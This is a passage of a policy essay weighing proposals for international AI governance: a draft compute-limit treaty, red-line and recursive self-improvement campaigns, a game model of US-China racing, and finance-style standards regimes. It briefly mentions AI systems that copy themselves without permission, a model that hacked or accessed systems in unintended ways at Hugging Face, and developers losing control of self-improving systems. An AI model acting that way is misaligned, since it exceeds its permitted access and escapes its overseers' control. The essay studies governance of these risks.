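| 10²⁴ FLOP | No training at all without an exemption | About 731 days |

Scher and colleagues tolerate the risk that someone could secretly pass the lowest threshold, because models of that size have so far seemed harmless. Secretly passing the middle threshold is more worrying, because someone could start from an open-weight model that is already far above the training limit. Ten weeks is practical for a secret project, although the memory rule would make it awkward to retrain the largest models on so few chips.

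### Research, enforcement and stages

Limiting compute would not be enough, because better training methods let developers get more from the same chips. The draft would therefore also restrict research into more capable general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and faster AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as drug discovery, could continue. To check compliance, officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

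They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Their closest precedent is American nuclear law, which since 1946 has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. The US Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional.

A state accused of breaking the treaty would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council could order an inspection, with access within 24 hours, and could call for sanctions if it found a violation. As a last resort, any party could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging a project by hacking, seizing its chips or bombing a data centre. States outside the treaty could also be targets. A party could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters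 first.

The council's consensus rule is a serious weakness because, as drafted, the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to also rely heavily on their own intelligence services, but those services can't demand entry to a building.

The paper also describes one possible path to such a treaty and beyond it, in six stages, but does not present it as a recommendation. In the first stage, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would begin tracking chips. In the second, they would set up secure communication channels, give notice of major training runs and exchange confidential information each year about their most important systems. They would not negotiate limits or test ways of checking them until the third stage. The full treaty would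 follow. Governments would use the time it gave them to work on alignment and other problems, and in the last stage they would allow superintelligence under safeguards.

The early stages look a lot like a security agreement. Someone who wants a halt and someone who only wants fewer cyberattacks could both support the infrastructure pledge and the hotline, and postpone their disagreement until the third stage.

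### Narrower calls for limits

Other campaigners have made requests that are less demanding, or at least less detailed, than the MIRI draft. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced at the UN on 22 September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or that people must never do with it. More than 200 prominent people signed, including ten Nobel laureates. They wanted strong enforcement by an independent body.

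The call suggested possible red lines, such as AI control of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and systems that copy themselves without permission, but left the choice to governments. This made it easy to support, because a government could back a ban on self-copying systems without believing in superintelligence. But the signatories also left the hardest part of the negotiation undone. In late November 2026, five weeks before the signatories' deadline, the UN secretary-general was still asking governments to begin talks on a common framework.

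By September 2026 many campaigners had settled on a more specific target, recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Katarina Slama, a former OpenAI researcher, told a conference in New York that as AI replaces more of the people in this process, it becomes extremely hard to ensure that the new system has the intended objective, according to El Cronista's *UN*.

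AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), issued with two other organisations on 24 September, asks governments to limit RSI until developers can do it safely. It asks them to turn companies' warning thresholds into a common threshold that independent experts can verify. It also asks them to create an authority with power to enforce rules, give auditors real access to companies and prepare ways to shut systems down in a crisis. The signatories wanted negotiations on international thresholds to begin at once.

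They were partly responding to the call for human control of AI that leaders from more than twenty countries had issued three days earlier. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the leaders asked companies to test models before deployment and governments to coordinate their standards. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could verify compliance and bring governments together when AI passed certain thresholds. The leaders did not name any thresholds or propose to stop anything.

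Campaigners disagree about how much RSI to forbid. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to ban the fully autonomous kind, which OpenAI and Anthropic say they haven't reached, according to BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement*. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns on AI risk. His *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026) asks every country to halt RSI, license AI companies, hold their executives criminally liable for serious harm and bar from its market any company that ignores basic safety requirements. Governments could adopt these measures one at a time, without waiting for a treaty. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) is closer to MIRI's position and calls on governments to ban superintelligence itself before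 another warning shot.

A ban on RSI would be hard to define, because companies hand over their research to AI gradually. The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) cites a filing for Anthropic's planned stock market listing, which says its model Claude writes over 90% of its own code. A ban on fully autonomous research would allow that, since people still direct the work, while a ban on all AI help would outlaw ordinary programming tools. AI Safety Connect's idea of starting from the companies' thresholds avoids some of this difficulty, but companies can change them, and FLI complains that Anthropic removed important ones for RSI in 2026.

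Some calls to slow AI development have come from inside the industry. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", which Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* describes as a call for a global slowdown. Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The first two depend mainly on companies, while governments would have the largest role in the third. Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators.

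The Future of Life Institute's statement accuses Anthropic of warning the public about recursive self-improvement while promoting it to investors as an advantage. This is a campaign group's account of a company it opposes. But Aguirre's reasons for wanting a binding law don't depend on whether Amodei is sincere. Even a company that meant its warnings would lose business to competitors if it slowed down alone, and an insincere one wouldn't keep a voluntary promise.

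### How sure a government would need to be

All these proposals depend on a danger whose size nobody can measure. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences. In it, 38% of respondents thought there was at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks, while most thought the chance was lower.

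Some researchers reject the whole approach. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will probably change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. They recommended that governments make society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and warned that trying to keep AI in a few hands could make things worse by concentrating power and creating single points of failure.

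Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of extinction is far too high, given that governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely, such as those in nuclear power. They don't think resilience would be enough, because some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be cheap to carry out and very hard to defend against. They also don't want to wait for clearer evidence, because once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control everyone who can run it, which is much harder than preventing the training. If the danger turned out to be smaller than they fear, leaders could end the halt early.

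The comparison with nuclear power is a little unfair, because engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident partly from how often pumps and valves fail, while the 10% figure summarizes opinions. But failure statistics for human extinction will never exist, so a government that required them before acting would never act.

A government would also need to know how much the treaty would reduce the risk. Cutting a 10% risk to 1% might justify giving up decades of medical and economic benefits from better AI, but cutting it to 9% would be much harder to justify. Scher and colleagues don't claim to know how much it would help, and they acknowledge that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

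### Whether compute limits would hold

Limits on compute get weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the two-year job on 16 chips would take about eight months after one year of progress, 12 weeks after two and less than four weeks after three. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may have cut the compute required by a factor of seven on its own.

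This is why Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training. They would also let the head of the technical body tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days before the council had to approve the change. These answers are sensible, but they rely heavily on the research ban, which is the hardest part of the treaty to check. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI without anyone noticing.

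Existing models pose a newer problem. The draft concentrates on training because, as of August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that running existing models would not do much to advance superintelligence. That assumption looks less safe now. FLI's statement cites a report by METR as evidence that AI had made Anthropic's development work nearly twice as fast. If so, a company could obey every limit on training while using its existing models to look for better methods. The draft would ban that research, but to detect it inspectors would have to examine what the models were doing, not just whether the chips were training a new one.

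Scher and colleagues had already warned that controls on the use of models would be more intrusive than controls on training, and gave this as a reason to act early. The events of 2026 make their call for urgency more persuasive, but also mean that governments could not adopt the 2025 text unchanged.

### Whether enforcement could start a war

A treaty that permits air strikes on data centres could cause the kind of disaster it is supposed to prevent. Scher and colleagues answer that states already use force against weapons programmes they fear, and that clear rules are safer than unspoken threats. Under the draft treaty, a state would normally first try sanctions and appeal to the UN Security Council. If it attacked, it would have to limit harm to civilians, explain its purpose publicly and stop once the danger was over. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the Executive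 Council would review the attack.

A treaty would in some ways be safer than Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each government has to guess which of its rivals' projects to sabotage. The parties would have agreed on a limit beforehand, and they could ask questions and request inspections before anyone attacked.

Mistakes would still be possible. One of the paper's precedents is Operation Desert Fox, in which the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998, partly to weaken its ability to make weapons of mass destruction. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons stockpile in 1991. Evidence about AI could be even harder to interpret, since a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a forbidden model or running a permitted one.

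The legal basis is doubtful too. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter's wording covers self-defence against an armed attack, and training a model isn't one. States outside the treaty would also not have promised to accept a strike peacefully, and some of them have nuclear weapons.

The threat of force is least credible against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Neither is likely to bomb the other over a disputed training run, and either could block the council from ruling against it. If one broke the treaty, a more believable penalty is that the other would leave it and resume training. This might deter a government that fears superintelligence, but would do little to restrain one that expects to win the race.

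## The case that rival states will not bind themselves

Nobody could force the United States or China to comply with a treaty like MIRI's, so both would have to keep wanting it. Sceptics think they won't, because each government expects AI to bring military and economic power and would rather accept some danger than let the other have that power alone. If the sceptics are right, drafting a better treaty won't help much.

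### The leader and the follower

The argument starts from the advantages AI might give a state. A government with better models than its rival could find flaws in the rival's computer networks first, plan operations faster and fly more drones than it has pilots to control. Its companies would earn more abroad and could spend some of the money on the next models. Some people expect far more. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that superintelligence would give a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world would be at stake in the race for it.

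Suppose that American models are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and the two governments discuss a limit on development. If both stop where they are, the United States keeps its lead and China agrees to stay behind. If both may develop up to the same ceiling, China catches up and the United States gives up its lead. Negotiators could look for a compromise, but any limit would either preserve the gap or change it, and so would favour one side.

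Realist political scientists make a general form of this argument. Joseph Grieco wrote in 1988 that states may turn down a deal that benefits both sides if they fear the other side will gain more, because a partner could later become an enemy. No court or police force has the authority over both governments to punish one that cheats.

The United States and China also have new reasons to distrust each other. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models by distillation, or training one model on the output of another. China's Commerce Ministry called the claim groundless and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026).

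These arguments are most persuasive when applied to limits on what states may build. Someone who doubts that rivals would keep to such limits could still expect them to keep a promise about terrorists and pathogens.

### A game with two states

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) models the case for racing, before criticising it, as a game in which two states each choose to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state gets more by racing whatever its rival does, yet both then end up with 2 when they could have had 3.

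The game says nothing explicit about disasters, so suppose that each racing state adds a probability *p* of a disaster that costs both states 10. For simplicity, the two probabilities are added together when both race. All the numbers are illustrative. One state's expected payoffs are then:

| | Its rival holds back | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 3 | 0 − 10*p* |
| **It races** | 4 − 10*p* | 2 − 20*p* |

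If the rival holds back, racing is better when 4 − 10*p* > 3, which means *p* < 0.1. If the rival races, racing is better when 2 − 20*p* > −10*p*, which means *p* < 0.2. A few values of *p* show what this does to the choice:

| *p* | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 1 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 0.15 | 3 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −1 | Do what the rival does |
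| 0.25 | 3 | 1.5 | −2.5 | −3 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

At 5%, both states would be better off under a treaty, but each could raise its payoff from 3 to 3.5 by cheating while the other complied. The treaty would therefore need inspections and penalties that lower a cheating state's payoff by more than 0.5 on average.

At 15%, each state prefers to hold back only if its rival does too, so its choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, it does better to hold back when *q* > 2 − 10*p*. That threshold is 0.5 at 15% and 0.9 at 11%. At 25%, a state holds back even if it is sure its rival will not, and a treaty would only confirm what both were going to do anyway.

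Governments act on how great they believe the danger is, whatever the true figure, so their beliefs determine whether there is an agreement both sides would keep without being forced to. If one government puts the danger at 5% and the other at 25%, the first races while the second holds back, and the cautious state fares worse. That state might gain more from convincing its rival of the danger than from any clause in a treaty.

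The thresholds depend heavily on the invented payoffs. If the disaster reduced payoffs by 100 instead of 10, they would fall to 1% and 2%. If racing alone were worth 8 instead of 4, a state would race against a restrained rival until *p* reached 50%. Adding the probabilities also overstates the joint risk, and if the two risks were independent, the second threshold would be about 28% instead of 20%. So the game can't show how dangerous AI would have to be before the United States and China held back. It does show why people who agree about how states behave can disagree about treaties, because they have different values of *p* in mind or different ideas of what winning is worth.

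### What Washington has said

American officials have talked about AI as a contest for most of Trump's second term. At the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*). He said it would "be won by building" (The Washington Times, 2025), and named power plants and chip factories. He also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (PBS, *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*, 2025). The United States did not sign the summit's statement.

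A year later, at the summit in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, called on governments to reject global governance of AI altogether. He said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In June 2026 the White House announced a directive on AI in national security agencies. The announcement, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), has a section headed "Driving American AI Dominance".

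Trump has been less consistent. In September he said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and told a Los Angeles audience by phone that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a hoax". In an interview with CBS's *60 Minutes*, broadcast on 8 November, he said "I don't mind guardrails" and that he was willing to work with Democrats on them. But he didn't want rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). He added that "China has no guardrails" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*).

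The claim that China has no AI rules is wrong. Since 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Those rules mostly govern the content a model produces, so they don't prove that China would slow down its developers. Still, a president who thinks his rival has no rules will see any rule he adopts as a handicap.

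The interviewer, Ross Douthat, also told Trump that some heads of AI companies speak of a 10% chance that the technology destroys humanity. Trump replied that China would have it anyway, and that the risk was less real than people say and could be managed, according to Lautier in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. In the game's terms, Trump thinks *p* is small.

Eleven days later Trump told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", or anything else that would "control or stifle" AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

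The two November statements are compatible if "guardrails" means American rules for American companies. Trump could accept such rules and repeal them if China pulled ahead, more easily than he could leave a treaty. Even at home, he has mostly worked against rules so far. Lautier notes that an order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge AI laws passed by states such as California.

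Still, a state whose position is "not if China has none", rather than "never", is in the middle range of the game, where it would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same. An international agreement is the obvious way to get that assurance. Trump has ruled out a broad agreement but left room for narrower deals, such as the incident channel with China.

### The White House accord

The administration responded to the accidents of summer 2026 with the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Trump compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

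The accord calls for internal teams, outside assessors and board committees to check each company's own controls. Those controls must cover the models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Unintended access of this kind is almost exactly what went wrong at Hugging Face, and a company that did everything in the accord would probably be safer than most were that summer.

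The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies will meet to set standards, but until they agree, each can choose its own auditor and largely decide how it is tested. The accord also does not limit what anyone may build, and the US government took on no duties towards other countries.

The signatories disagreed about what came next. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president's leadership. The text allows either view, since it says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

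This is good evidence for the sceptics. After a run of alarming incidents, with the public paying attention and six companies willing to sign something, the administration still preferred a promise to a law. A government that won't bind its own companies is unlikely to let other countries help bind them. The evidence would be weaker if Congress later wrote the accord's controls into law, because American negotiators could then offer other countries rules that already applied at home.

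### What Beijing has said

China's government talks much more warmly about international rules. At the APEC summit of November 2025, which Trump skipped, Xi Jinping proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation that could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Chinese officials suggested basing it in Shanghai. In July 2026 Xi gave a speech there on building a "just and equitable" system of global AI governance, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) quotes his call for a "symphony of global cooperation" in its headline.

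That summer, Xi also said that AI should be "always under human control" and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

Yet when Amodei called for a global slowdown in September, the Chinese response was hostile. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for the Foreign Ministry, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China.

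In his essay, Amodei asked for cooperation with China on the pace of AI development, but he also wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world, and wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* notes that he wanted his country to stay ahead while strengthening its safeguards. To a Chinese official, this is a request to accept second place. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that each country wants to make sure the other can't get a technological chokehold on it. She asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's computing power.

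China rejected one slowdown, whose terms favoured the United States, and its ministry's statement does not make clear whether it would refuse every other kind. But Xi's proposals, as these news reports describe them, concern shared rules and technical standards, and he has not paired them with a cap on China's own models. A sceptic could say that Xi gives up little by making such proposals, because a country that is behind in AI loses nothing by praising rules in general, and a new organisation in Shanghai would add to China's influence.

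The Shenzhen meeting in November did not settle whether the United States and China will bind themselves. In the Chinese account, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, and Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the account describes no specific safety mechanism. Neither leader has said what he would give up, so Trump could call for cooperation on the same day that he rejected global regulation.

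### Countries outside the race

Most governments can't win this race, and many couldn't enter it. If the game included a third country with no frontier models, that country could not gain the 4 that goes to a lone racer, but it would lose 10 in a disaster like everyone else. When both powers race at *p* = 0.05, the third country's expected loss is 1. It would therefore favour restraint at values of *p* where the United States and China would both race.

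The day before Trump spoke in Shenzhen, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global governance of AI an "enormous risk" and said it was "past time" for international frameworks, according to Daily Sabah. Canada had signed the Paris Call nine days earlier.

Middle powers have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the large markets of Europe and Asia matter to every AI company. But governments can use that leverage to pursue a lead in AI as well as to press for restraint. The Netherlands signed the Paris Call, and officials also expected it to join the San Francisco Declaration, which is meant to keep technology from hostile states. A country that relies on American protection may not want to threaten to shut American companies out of its market.

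Poorer countries also worry about being left without the technology at all. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that developing countries were falling behind "at a fundamental inflection point". He offered them packages of American AI, volunteers to help install it and a new fund at the World Bank, all without global governance. Xi offers cheap open models and a seat in a new organisation. A government that needs better clinics and schools may reasonably take both offers, and a treaty that froze development would have to promise that government something comparable.

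Countries that already resent the nuclear powers' privileges would be hard to persuade to accept the MIRI draft, because they would see similar privileges in a council run by the United States and China. They might still prefer it to an uncontrolled race, particularly if the limits allowed AI in medicine and farming and the two powers shared what they already had. Middle powers and poorer countries therefore have good reasons to want the two leaders bound, but much less reason to give up their own access to AI in return.

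### A treaty that leaves out national security

The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a difficult case for the sceptics because it is a binding treaty and the United States signed it. The Council, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Biden administration signed that day, along with Britain, the European Union, Israel and several smaller European countries. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025.

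Article 3 of the convention explains how so many governments could agree. It has several layers:

- **National security.** A party need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". Those activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.
- **Defence.** Matters of national defence are outside the convention altogether.
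- **Research.** The convention does not cover systems still in research and development, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- **Companies.** A party must address the risks from private companies, but it can choose between applying the convention's obligations to them and taking other suitable measures.

A government may choose to apply the convention to its intelligence services, but the convention never covers its armed forces. The convention doesn't define "national security interests", so in practice each government initially decides what falls under them. No international court enforces the convention. Parties report to a joint conference and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

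If a state's intelligence agency paid a company to train a model that can break into foreign networks, the agency could invoke the convention's national security exemption, and the company's training run might count as research. Other international law could still apply to what the agency did with the model, but a worried neighbouring state would have few grounds for complaint under the convention.

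The convention takes effect a little over three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council, have ratified it. None had done so by mid-2025, though some may have since, and the Council's treaty office keeps the current list. The United States looks unlikely to ratify it while Trump opposes international regulation. China did not take part in the negotiations, so it could join only by invitation once the convention was in force.

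The convention's exemption is discouraging for a security-first agreement, because a pledge to protect model weights or spare power grids would have to bind governments in the very area they exempted. But by avoiding military competition, the convention's drafters did find a subject on which many governments would accept legal duties, so sceptics go too far if they say that states will sign nothing binding on AI.

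### *Against racing to AGI*

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two philosophers, think that even a selfish state should not race. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. They break the case for racing into four assumptions:

1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls it while rivals don't gets a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate everyone else.
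3. A state's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some rival is racing already or is likely to.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept the first and third claims but dispute the second and fourth. They first argue, however, that racing is a bad bet even if all four are true.

Technical work on alignment, which racers tend to assume will make AGI safe, would deal only with the danger of a system that pursues its own goals. It would not stop a small group from using obedient AI to seize power, a losing state from starting a war to prevent its rival's victory, or people from gradually handing control to machines because competition rewards it. Those dangers require laws and institutions, which take longer to build than a race allows. Racing also makes safety research less useful. A test that finds a dangerous ability helps only if the developer can then stop, and a developer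 in a race is under pressure to carry on. For these reasons, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from 2 to 1 for the case where both states race.

They then question how much a state would gain by racing alone. A state might need to be far ahead to dominate its rivals, and a large lead is hard to keep because rivals can steal the model weights, train their own models on the leader's output or sabotage its data centres. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leader might pull further ahead, but it would also be more likely to lose control of its own systems, in which case no state would have the advantage. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3.

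That second change greatly weakens the sceptics' argument. If 3 replaces 4 in the game with disasters and the other numbers stay the same, racing against a restrained rival gives 3 − 10*p*, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint for any risk above zero. There is then no level of risk at which states would race whatever they expected their rival to do. A state that expects its rival to race will still race if *p* is under 0.2, so trust is the only remaining problem. At a 5% risk, a state would hold back if it thought its rival was more than 75% likely to do so too.

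The argument about theft raises a problem for the security-first approach. If a lead is worth less because rivals can steal it, protecting model weights better makes a lead worth more. Companies have good reasons to guard their weights against terrorists and criminals. But a pledge to do so, without any agreement on development, could make racing more attractive to whichever country was ahead.

On the fourth assumption, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many of the best models were open. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public statements nor the evidence on its spending supported the view that it was racing. If China was not racing, an American race could prompt it to start.

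Part of this argument is out of date. Trump now says openly that whoever wins in AI wins everything, and his administration's stated aim is dominance. China's position is less clear, since its leaders call for cooperation while its companies compete hard. But the point about provoking a rival is stronger now than in 2025. When Chinese officials hear that China must never be allowed to lead, they have more reason to doubt that the United States would hold back if China did.

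Finally, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because states that cooperate could also share safety research and build trust. Game theorists call the resulting game a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together but only a hare alone, so each will wait for the stag if he trusts the other to wait too. States in this position will cooperate without being forced if they have good reason to believe each other.

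The increase to 5 is the least convincing step, because it counts the benefits of successful cooperation, and sceptics doubt that cooperation would succeed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size, and they concede that there are few concrete proposals for enforcing an agreement. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, a case they consider unrealistic because no government is certain to race and each can influence the other. The paper therefore does not answer sceptics who think Washington or Beijing has already decided to race. If either might still be persuaded, the next question is what could make its promises believable.

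## The case for shared standards without a treaty

A government's promises are easier to believe once it has put them into its own law, so supporters of shared standards would start with domestic law and leave a treaty for later. They want governments to agree on common tests for dangerous models, rules for reporting incidents and levels of security. Each government would then impose these standards on its own companies and would keep its right to build any system it chose.

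Supporters of shared standards accept much of what sceptics say about treaties. Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both leading powers at present, because Washington prefers to shield its industry and Beijing can't let outsiders examine its model weights and training. But Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a workable pact needs shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, not trust between the two governments. Most standards proposals rely on trade for those brakes.

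### How a voluntary standard gains force

Governments can give force to a voluntary standard by buying only from suppliers that meet it. American federal agencies, for example, generally buy cloud computing only from suppliers that have passed a common security assessment. Governments that buy AI for hospitals or armed forces could require agreed safety tests in the same way, without a new law. This would put little pressure on a developer with few government customers.

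Insurers can have a similar effect. Before covering a ship, they usually want it approved by a classification society, a body that sets and checks technical rules for ships, so an owner who ignores the rules will struggle to trade. An AI developer that skipped its tests might likewise pay more for cover. But insurers set prices from past losses, and there have been far fewer serious AI accidents than shipwrecks. Insurance also works poorly for the worst cases. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to insure against damage beyond what would bankrupt it, and no insurer could pay for a pandemic.

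Access to foreign markets is probably the strongest incentive to adopt shared standards without a treaty, and Macron hoped to use it for the Paris Call. The financial sector has the most experience with this approach.

### What happened in finance

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Robert Trager (2026), who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, recounts in *Foreign Affairs* that the G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. The FATF is not based on a treaty and does not send inspectors into banks.

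According to Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), FATF judges governments against 40 recommendations, on matters such as checking customers' identities and reporting suspicious payments, and 11 tests of whether a country's system works in practice. Assessors publish a report on each country and follow its progress for three years. Countries with serious weaknesses may go on a "grey list" for closer monitoring, and the worst go on a "black list".

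FATF's *High risk and other monitored jurisdictions* explains that these public warnings press countries to fix their weaknesses in order to keep their place in the world economy. Banks supply most of the pressure. A bank that mishandles a high-risk customer can face fines of billions of dollars and lose the partners it needs to make dollar payments, so many banks avoid listed countries. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Trager notes that FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and that about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

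So standards without legal force can change what states do. But FATF has had much less success with countries that are already isolated. Its black list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar (FATF, 2026). Iran sent progress reports in 2024 and 2025, but FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action* records no material change in its status.

A 2022 FATF review found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012, but that most did much worse at putting them into practice.

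Powerful members also get gentler treatment. In 2016 assessors gave the United States the lowest possible mark for its rules on revealing who really owns a company, yet FATF has never put it on the grey list. Congress passed a law to fix the problem, but in 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it. Poorer countries are less able to back out of the rules like this. Grey-listed countries also tend to receive less development aid, sometimes even after they leave the list.

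### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed something similar for AI. States would found an International AI Organization (IAIO) and agree on minimum standards. The IAIO would certify each state's regulatory system, and each state would regulate its own companies. For example, an American developer would answer to American regulators, and the IAIO would decide whether the American rules and their enforcement were good enough.

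Airlines already operate under a system like this. America's Federal Aviation Administration judges whether other countries' aviation authorities meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, a country that lacks the necessary laws, for example, falls into Category 2, and its airlines can't add new flights to the United States. Poor regulation can therefore hold back even a well-run airline, which gives the airline a reason to lobby its government to regulate better.

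In the AI version, a state would have to ban imports of goods that incorporate AI from uncertified countries to be certified, and it might also have to stop exporting AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to those countries. A carmaker in a certified country, for instance, couldn't sell its cars in another certified country if their driving software came from an uncertified one.

Trager and colleagues think a few major states could start the organisation and draw in the rest. Whether that would work depends on how much trade the founders control. Suppose AI trade is worth 10 to a country, complying with the standards costs 2, and members trade AI only with each other. Let *s* be the share of the country's AI trade that it does with members:

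Loss from staying out = 10*s*

Loss from joining = 10(1 − *s*) + 2

Joining is the better choice when 10*s* > 10(1 − *s*) + 2, or *s* > 0.6. The figures are invented and leave out any benefit from greater safety, but they show that early members could lose more trade than they keep, and that the club attracts others only once it is large. FATF avoided this problem because its founders included most of the main financial centres and it usually asks for extra checks instead of a complete ban. An AI club without the United States and China would have few of the leading models, although it could include the countries that make most of the chipmaking machinery.

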